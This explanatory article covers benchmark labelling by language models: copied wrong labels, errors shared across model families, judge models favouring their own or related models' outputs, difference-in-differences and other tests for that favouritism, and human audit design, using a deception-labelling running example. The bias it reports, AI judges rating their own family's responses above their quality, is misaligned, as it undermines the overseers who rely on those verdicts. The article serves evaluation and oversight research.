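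These copying rates are approximate. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged 81% of the flagged labels wrong or debatable. The method relies on strong models rejecting a label, so it misses errors that most strong models share. Copying rates are therefore probably higher across all wrong labels than across the flagged ones.

### Unrelated models often make the same mistakes

Choosing a labeller from a family that is not in the ranking may not avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the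 figures were 42% and 13%.

The copying rate is the 60% multiplied by the share of mislabelled questions the model gets wrong, because a model that answers correctly hasn't copied the label. If a model gets 80% of L's mislabelled questions wrong and matches L's answer on 60% of those, its copying rate is 48%. If it matched L's answer only by chance, the rate would be 27%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models predict this agreement.

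| Characteristic | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | No data | +7.6 points |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | about +5.5 points | about +1.4 points |
| Further increase if both are | +2.6 points | +2.3 points |

On HELM, accuracy predicts how often two models give the same wrong answer better than a shared company does. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong, compared with about 62% for two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture matters more than accuracy. Some agreement is also hard to explain from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong,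 although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

One study took the most accurate model from each provider on HELM and used its answers as the key for scoring the other models. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labeller, because they earned credit for mistakes they shared with it. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the labeller had got wrong. Models related to the labeller often gained the most.

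Leaving the labeller's family out of the ranking removes only that last advantage. The remaining models still differ in how often they make the same mistakes as the labeller, and on HELM the most accurate models tend to share the most mistakes with it.

### Similarity to the judge

The HELM experiment used a fixed answer key. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in verdicts on free-form answers. Its measure of how similar two models are, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), adjusts for how often accurate models agree just because both are right. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

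For observed agreement, they take the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer option, multiply them and add up the products, then average the totals over all questions. If only the final answers are available, this is simply the share of questions on which the models agree. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options, it is

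a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas a measure that records only whether each model was right would count them as agreement.

Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once without. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

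Goel and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across all nine judges. Some of this reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. They were generally weaker for the larger judges. The researchers caution that they did not establish causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

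They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a benchmark builder who picks the strongest available labeller will get fewer wrong labels, but the strongest evaluated models will give the same wrong answer on a larger share of them.

### Whether the pattern holds for 2026 models

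Several 2026 studies report error correlations, which are 1 when two models fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their failures are unrelated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could grade. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. The figures below come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

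| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier judges | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The 2025 finding still holds. Models from different families share many errors, and in two of the four rows family makes almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge. This suggests frontier models resemble one another because they are similarly capable, although the experiment could not identify the cause. Choosing a less capable labeller may therefore reduce copying by the top models but produce more wrong labels on some tasks. On RewardBench the frontier judges were clearly more accurate, but most of that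 advantage disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences.

Gorbett and colleagues found the largest difference between families, but it had little practical effect. Model pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% by chance alone. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 still raises it to 8.2%, so a difference in correlation of this size has little effect. Making both models more accurate would reduce both the overlap due to chance and the amount added by correlation.

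### When wrong labels leave the ranking intact

Some benchmark builders accept that a model-written answer key contains errors but argue that the ranking is still sound. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* for a set of 57,750 engineering questions. GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and three judge models scored responses against the references from 1 to 5. They first argue that errors in the references "affect all models equally".

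In the formula, this is true when every model has the same error copying rate. The term ec is then the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on r. On a yes/no test, the score gaps between models are also exactly right. With more options, models with the same error copying rate can still differ in how many mislabelled questions they answer correctly, and their scores won't show this difference.

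A ranking can also stay correct when models copy wrong labels at different rates, if the differences in accuracy are large enough. This happens on a yes/no test when the wrong labels fall on questions at random. A model that is right 90% of the time then copies 10% of the wrong labels, and one that is right 87% of the time copies 13%. The better model copies less, so the scores move closer together but stay in order. A language model's wrong labels, however, tend to fall on questions that other models also get wrong, so they are not random.

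ERI gives no reason to expect all models to copy equally. GPT-5 ranked first with an average score of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30. Like GPT-5, the model that wrote the references and one of the judges come from OpenAI, although the paper says that the writer, the evaluated models and the judges share no training pipeline. All three judges produced the same ranking, but they worked from the same references.

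Copying could still explain GPT-5's lead only if many references were wrong. A wrong reference can lower a model's score on one item by at most four points, from 5 to 1. Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the references are wrong. If that is right, GPT-5 could gain no more than 0.07 points over Claude Sonnet 4 on average, even if it copied every error and Claude copied none. Its actual lead was 0.17 points. If 10% of the references were wrong, GPT-5 would have to copy errors at a rate about 43 percentage points higher than Claude's to account for the whole lead.

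The 1.7% is the share of items on which all three top models did badly. The reasoning is that strong models would answer correctly and lose points when the reference was wrong. This method finds only the errors that the top models do not share, and one of those models is GPT-5 itself. If all three together rejected only a quarter of the wrong references, the 1.7% would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 7%.

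Strong models can agree on a wrong answer, which weakens another of the paper's arguments for its references. It treats high scores for all three top models, which occurred on 68.8% of items, as evidence that the references are sound. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem where all four models in a panel answered 1,900 kJ/mol, following the convention of reporting the quantity per mole. The expected answer was the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven families gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of 1,000 language-inference items. On 9.1% of those, the verdict contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators.

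GPT-5 probably deserves first place on ERI, since wrong labels could explain its lead only if the error rate were high and copying were very unequal. The order of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 is much less certain, because they are only 0.01 points apart and Naser and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them.

### When the label is a verdict on the response

A deception benchmark usually has no key to copy. The labelling model reads different transcripts for each evaluated model, so the label error rate can also differ from model to model. If v is the share of a model's transcripts that contain a violation, then

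share flagged = v × recall + (1 − v) × false-flag rate

Recall here covers that model's violations alone, and the false-flag rate is the share of its honest transcripts that the labeller wrongly flags.

The ranking in the running example reversed because L's errors were spread unevenly across the models. L caught 7 of the 26 violations (27%) by its relatives, A and B, but 18 of the 24 (75%) by the other three models. It also falsely flagged 25 of the other models' 576 honest transcripts and none of the 374 from A and B. Favouritism could explain the low recall on A and B, but so could misconceptions that L shares with them.

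For verdicts, errors affect all models equally when recall and the false-flag rate are the same for every model. If recall is also higher than the false-flag rate, models with more violations get more flags on average, which preserves the expected order but shrinks the gaps. For example, if L caught half of every model's violations and falsely flagged 2.6% of every model's honest transcripts, B, with 14 violations, would get about 12 flags, and C, with 6, would get about 8. Chance could more easily reverse this difference of about four flags than the original difference of eight violations.

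## Testing whether a labelling model favours its own family

Favouritism and shared misconceptions are both possible reasons why L, in the running example, misses so many violations by its relatives A and B. A model shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for other models in its family. Both are hard to test for because the tester needs an independent way to judge the output's quality.

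### The gap between a judge's own outputs and everyone else's

The simplest test compares the scores a judge gives its own family with the scores it gives other models. L flags 7 of the 400 transcripts from A and B (1.8%) and 43 of the 600 from C, D and E (7.2%). But a fair judge would produce the same gap if A and B deceived less.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between a model's scores for its own work and its scores for other models' work can be misleading. Ten models each made 30 story outlines by picking 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 outlines on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own outlines 1.09 points higher than the rest, the largest gap in the study, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's outlines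 near the top. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own outlines 0.90 points lower than the rest. Differences in the quality of the outlines explain much of both gaps.

A labelling model can favour its own family even if it scores that family's outputs no higher than average. If the outputs are worse than average, favouritism can raise their scores to the average.

### Checking the judge's choices against correct answers

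Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, in mathematics (MATH500), factual knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures:

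- **Legitimate self-preference ratio.** Of the pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, the share in which that answer was correct.
- **Harmful self-preference propensity.** Of the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, the share in which it chose that answer anyway.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the eleven models, scored high on both measures in mathematics, with a legitimate ratio of about 97% and a harmful propensity of about 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 180 of 200 such pairs and wrong in 20, and the judge chooses its own answer in 176 of the 180 and 16 of the 20. Its legitimate ratio is the share of its votes for itself that are correct, which is 176 out of 192, or 92%. Its harmful propensity is the share of its wrong answers that it still chooses, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

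Stronger models tended to have higher values on both measures. A benchmark that uses a strong judge will therefore contain few harmful votes, but they will be concentrated on the questions the judge gets wrong.

The harmful propensity still does not establish favouritism. A model that has reached a wrong answer will often accept the same answer from any other model. It may also be unable to judge the question, and if it picked at random it would choose its own wrong answer half the time.

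### Comparing the judge with other judges

Most alignment benchmarks have no correct answers to check against, but a tester can compare several judges' scores for the same responses. Suppose judge X scores its own family 0.4 points higher than the other judges do. Some of this may be general leniency, so the tester also compares scores for models outside all the judges' families. If X scores those 0.1 points higher than the other judges do, the estimated favouritism is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The quality of the responses cancels out because all the judges score the same ones.

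In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a benchmark of emotional support in conversation. Three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, scored 28 models from 1 to 10 in Chinese and English. The paper gives the calculation for the OpenAI judge, GPT-5.1.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's scores for OpenAI models, relative to the other judges | +0.016 | +0.147 |
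| GPT-5.1's scores for neutral models, relative to the other judges | −0.263 | −0.062 |
| **Difference in differences** | **+0.279** | **+0.209** |
| Same calculation without GPT-5.1 as an evaluated model | +0.263 | +0.169 |

In Chinese, GPT-5.1 was stricter than the other judges with neutral models but gave OpenAI models almost the same scores as they did, so its bias doesn't show in the OpenAI scores alone. The last row leaves out GPT-5.1's verdicts on itself, so the remaining effect is family preference. An advantage of 0.2 points matters here because the top three models in English (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4) are within 0.06 points of one another.

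The test assumes that the average gap between a fair judge's scores and the other judges' scores is the same for its own family as for neutral models. This assumption can fail when a judge uses more of the scale than the others. Such a judge scores strong models higher than the others do and weak models lower, so it will appear to favour its family if the family's models are strong. A benchmark builder can reduce this problem by choosing neutral models that the other judges score about as highly as the family.

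In the running example, human labels can replace the other judges' labels. L flags transcripts from A and B 4.8 percentage points less often than people do, and transcripts from the other models 3.2 points more often. The difference in differences is 7.9 points in favour of L's relatives. This is a good estimate of how much A and B gain from L's errors, but it does not show why L makes them.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

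Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, try to separate favouritism from poor judgment. For each question the judge model answered wrongly, they ask it to choose between its own answer and a better reference answer. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer and ask it to choose again. The question is equally hard both times, but the second time the judge has no answer of its own to favour.

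Let s(x, a, r) be the probability that the judge votes for answer a over a reference answer r to question x. The self-preference on that question is

d(x) = s(x, judge's own answer, r) − s(x, other model's answer, r)

The final measure is the average of d(x) over questions on which both answers are worse than the reference. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. When several other models also failed a question, the researchers average over their answers.

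They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The baseline removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer had a statistically significant effect. But the results for individual judges vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Left after subtracting the baseline |
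|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The 89.6% reduction mainly shows a flaw in the earlier measure, which counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference. A judge that voted at random would score 50% on that measure and zero on the new one, a reduction of 100%, although it never had a preference to remove. The figure also averages over judges with opposite results. In mathematics the average reduction was 98.8%, but seven of the eleven judges ended below zero, while Qwen2.5-72B kept a preference of 20 points. The 20-point estimate comes from only 20 questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

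One objection is that a judge may find its own wrong answer more convincing than a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues tested this using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so any remaining preference probably doesn't come only from believing a particular wrong answer.

The standard of quality is weaker on open-ended tasks, because language models also decided which answers were worse. For translation, truthfulness and following instructions, the researchers took the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For news summaries they used GPT-5, which is an OpenAI model like the two judges they were testing, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-5 is lenient towards OpenAI models, it will mark their summaries as worse only when they are clearly bad. The judges would then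 be comparing their own very poor summaries with less flawed ones from other models, which could produce a negative result like GPT-4's. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future studies use human labels.

They also retested Chen and colleagues' finding that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the baseline in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that a judge is fair because it explains its reasoning.

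### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use a baseline that does not require the judge to have failed. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

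Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. It does not correct for general preferences in style, although the paper presents it as doing so. In a pair of answers from other models, either can be the designated one, so a consistent choice counts as a success when the chosen answer is designated and as a failure when the other is. On average, the baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. If a judge favours bullet points and uses them heavily in its own answers, its preference for them still counts as self-preference.

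The quality scores are a further source of error. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and for 79.8% of pairs they agreed with the models about whether the two answers were equally good. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher. Some pairs scored as equal will still contain a better answer, and the judge may be right to choose it.

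### A study in which every judge favoured itself

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on medical questions, and its results contrast with the mixed results above. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with names hidden and the order randomised. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

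On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's overall ranks and win rates.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, by the other judges | By the judge itself | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
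| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The eight judges gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4. If they had all ranked their own answers correctly, the average would have been 4.5, so at least some of them ranked their own answers too high. An individual judge's high ranking of its own answers may reflect real merits that the others missed, but this can't explain the average across all eight.

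Poor judgment doesn't explain this preference either, although Roytburg and colleagues propose it as the explanation for most earlier findings. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. That would raise the two Qwen models' answers, which the other judges ranked near the bottom, but lower those of Claude Opus 5, which the other judges ranked second on average. Opus instead moved its own answers up to first. Six of the eight judges gave their own answers an average rank better than 4.5, so random ranking alone can't explain their preference.

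The study, however, lacks Roytburg and colleagues' main control, which is matched answers from other models. Suppose a model wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy. It may recommend the drug and then rank its own answer highly, but it might rank any other answer that recommended the drug highly too. Without the control, the researchers can't tell how much of the 1.22 positions comes from shared errors or shared ideas of a good answer. They also had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments. The study therefore gives strong evidence that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but weaker evidence that they do so because the answers are their own.

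If GPT-5.6 Sol is the only judge, its own answers rise by almost three places whatever the cause. The cause matters when a benchmark builder tries to fix the problem, because hiding the judge's own style won't help if the judge is giving higher scores to answers with a medical error.

The size of the effect also depends on the task and the measure. It was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference (1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions). GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. One explanation is that Terra gives every model low scores, so a comparison of raw scores would hide its preference for its own answers.

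### Favour towards related models

Many benchmark builders leave the labelling model out of the ranking but include other models from its family. This keeps the ranking fair only if the labelling model doesn't favour those models.

The medical study suggests that they do not. Judges from the same family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, and conclude that they cannot isolate the effect on the related model. Their two published averages are enough for an estimate, however, provided that both weight all answers equally. Let a be the number of positions a judge adds to its own answer and b the number it adds to its relative's, both compared with the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, and the earlier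 figure of 1.22 compares the judge with seven others, one of which is its relative:

(a + b) / 2 = 1.27

a − b/7 = 1.22

The solution is a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.15. On average, judges in this study raised their relatives' answers about four fifths as much as their own. Leaving the judge out of the ranking would therefore remove only part of the advantage. These averages cover four families, which may differ a great deal.

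Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured both kinds of preference against human ratings. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families responded to 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each response on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then scored the same responses. The researchers fitted a regression, which can be written in simplified form as

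judge's score = severity + (slope × human score) + self bonus + family bonus + error

Each judge has its own severity and slope, which allows for judges that are stricter than people or less sensitive to quality. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own responses, and the family bonus only to responses from other models in its family. The full model also adjusts for each quality being rated.

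GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the human ratings predicted, and GPT and Claude judges did the same for other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. The effects were small, but the typical boost a model gave its own responses was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

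Human ratings are an imperfect control. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found low agreement between raters after correcting for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. If a family's responses are better in ways that the ratings miss, the regression counts the difference as favouritism. The researchers obtained similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models, which makes this error less likely. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. They also left out prompts that asked for anything harmful, so the study provides little evidence about judging safety.

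*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an alignment benchmark. It tested whether models follow the behavioural rules that their own developers publish, such as OpenAI's rule against preachy refusals. The researchers first used a judge from the same developer as the evaluated model. Anthropic's model followed 82% of the rules by this measure, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers then averaged the verdicts of three judges, one from each developer, and report that the scores were not very different.

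This suggests that developers' own judges did not inflate their models' scores much, but it is a weak test. Each developer's judge is one of the three in the average, which reduces any difference by a third. A judge that was strict in general but lenient with its own family could also end up close to the average, as GPT-5.1 did in Chinese on *CompanionBench*. A difference-in-differences comparison would separate general strictness from leniency towards the judge's own family.

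### What might cause the preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often identify their own news summaries, and that models that were better at this also favoured their own summaries more. This led to the hypothesis that judges favour their own text because they recognise it.

Later evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it is weak. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no self-preference after subtracting their baseline, although this result is less secure because GPT-5 helped set the standard. Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, which should have made recognition easy, but self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. A distinctive style could also make a text easier to recognise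 and more attractive to the judge, without recognition causing the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that language-model judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. Judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and text from related models may be too, so this preference could explain why judges favour their own family as well as themselves. It would also fit Li, Sun and colleagues' finding of preference leakage, where judges favoured models that had learned from the judges' own responses.

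Chae and colleagues argue against this explanation. In their experiment, a simple classifier could identify which model wrote a story outline 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Since the models' outlines were distinguishable, a judge's own outlines should have been the most familiar to it. Yet self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after they controlled for outline quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

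But the models had picked from a list of ready-made sentences instead of writing their own, which removed differences in wording. Self-preference also disappeared, as the familiar-wording explanation predicts. The result counts against a preference for familiar choices of content, at least in fiction, but is little evidence about a preference for familiar phrasing.

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own outlines with outlines by another model that the judge had previously scored about equally. They then told the judge that each outline was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Describing an outline as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points relative to describing it as another model's, and whether the description was true made no detectable difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for outlines described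 as their own and also lowered them for outlines described as another model's.

The effect was less consistent when the same judges scored research proposals on a ten-point scale. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

The words "your own" had a clear effect here, while revealing model names had almost none in the medical study. A model may not connect a specific product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous, but neither study tested this explanation. A builder should remove both from the judge's instructions, since a judge doesn't need them to assess a response. Removing names is not enough to make a judge fair, because the full 1.22 positions in the medical study occurred with names hidden.

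Of the three explanations, familiar wording fits the blind results best, but none of these studies changed only the wording of a response. Until a study does this for alignment tasks, benchmark builders should measure the preference without assuming a cause.

### Choosing a test for the budget

A builder with almost no money can start with a difference in differences. This needs verdicts from at least two more judges of different families, and several evaluated models unrelated to any judge. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 short responses. At that rate, two extra verdicts on each of the 1,000 transcripts in the running example would cost about $40, though long transcripts would cost more. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations are enough to detect a small to medium difference in scores. When violations are rare, the test needs many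 more transcripts because most pairs of verdicts will be identical.

The result shows whether the judge treats its own family differently from how other judges treat it. If it does, the builder should assume the family's scores are too high, even if the cause is unclear. If it does not, all the judges may still share blind spots.

If the builder can pay for human labels on a few hundred transcripts, Roytburg and colleagues' baseline can be adapted to verdicts on single responses. People identify violations by models in the judge's family and by other models, preferably in the same scenarios and of similar seriousness. The builder then compares how often the judge catches the violations in each group. In the running example, L catches 7 of 26 violations by models in its own family and 18 of 24 by the others, a difference of 48 percentage points with a margin of error of about 24 points. The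 same comparison on honest transcripts would show whether L wrongly flags unrelated models more often than related ones.

Yang and colleagues estimate that human labels for their 2,000 responses would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500, assuming three annotators each spent two to three minutes on every response at $25 an hour. At that rate, labelling 300 transcripts would cost $750 to $1,125. But if only 5% of the transcripts contain violations, a random sample of 300 would include about 15 with violations, too few to compare two groups.

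Builders with a larger budget can run a regression like the one in *Play Favorites*, using human labels for every evaluated model. It can estimate self-preference and family preference separately while adjusting for how strictly the judge scores, but only if the family includes at least one model besides the judge. Builders should run it on their own benchmark with the exact judge they plan to use, because a result for one version or task is a poor guide to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own in the medical study.

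## Designing a human audit of model-made labels

The strongest tests of family preference compare the labelling model with people, so they depend on a good human audit. The labelling method matters as much as the number of items, because people who see a model's answer first tend to adopt it.

### The procedure

An audit of L's verdicts in the running example could go as follows.

1. Write a rubric that defines a deceptive transcript and includes some borderline cases. Try it out on a few dozen transcripts, fix whatever people interpret differently, and leave those transcripts out of the audit.
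2. Draw the sample.
3. Remove L's verdict, L's explanation and the evaluated model's name from every transcript, including places where the model names itself.
4. Have at least two people label each transcript without consulting each other. Let them answer "cannot tell".
5. Settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person, still without showing anyone L's verdict.
6. Keep everyone's first answers alongside the settled labels.

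Human auditors should use the same rubric as the labelling model, because if their definitions differ, they can disagree without either making a mistake. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the human expert used the same codebook as the judge. Auditors also need the evidence the labelling model had, such as the evaluated model's reasoning.

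The first answers matter because labels settled by discussion don't show how difficult the task was. Two people who disagree on a third of the transcripts and then discuss them will produce labels that look unanimous. Only their first answers show how well people agree unaided, and L can hardly be expected to agree with people much better than that.

If labelling every item twice costs too much, a second person can label only part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one expert labelled 320 responses and another relabelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which tests whether models invent facts about their users, used only one annotator for its 400 claims. The annotator couldn't see the judge's label, its reasoning or the evaluated model's identity, but without a second annotator, nobody can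 tell the judge's mistakes from the annotator's.

Some benchmarks combine several model decisions into one label. If a label depends on three decisions, each independently right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) audited the final labels that determine its scores. It used six raters, four people and two language models. The paper reports the judge's agreement with each group separately as well as pooled, but only the figure for the human group counts as a human audit.

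### Why people should label before they see the model's answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people review a model's suggestions. Their 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

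A control group worked unaided. In the three experimental conditions, annotators saw GPT-4's labels as "suggested tags", as "suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form. The first row below covers all three experimental conditions, and the other rows compare the control group with the "suggested tags" condition.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between people's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
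| GPT-4's average F1, measured against people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's F1 on "health education and support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Excerpts that people labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, but its F1 rose by 0.32 on average, and by 0.56 on one theme, because the people's labels had moved closer to GPT-4's. The same happened with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, although most groups felt more confident.

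The suggestions may also have improved some labels by pointing out themes that people had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, reports several cases in which a model caught something the annotators had missed. But Schroeder and colleagues' F1 scores don't show whether the labels improved or the annotators deferred to GPT-4, because GPT-4 had helped write the answers it was scored against. *WhoSaidIt* avoids this problem by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made their first judgment. An audit can do the same, using people's first answers to measure L's accuracy. Their revised answers may then make better gold labels.

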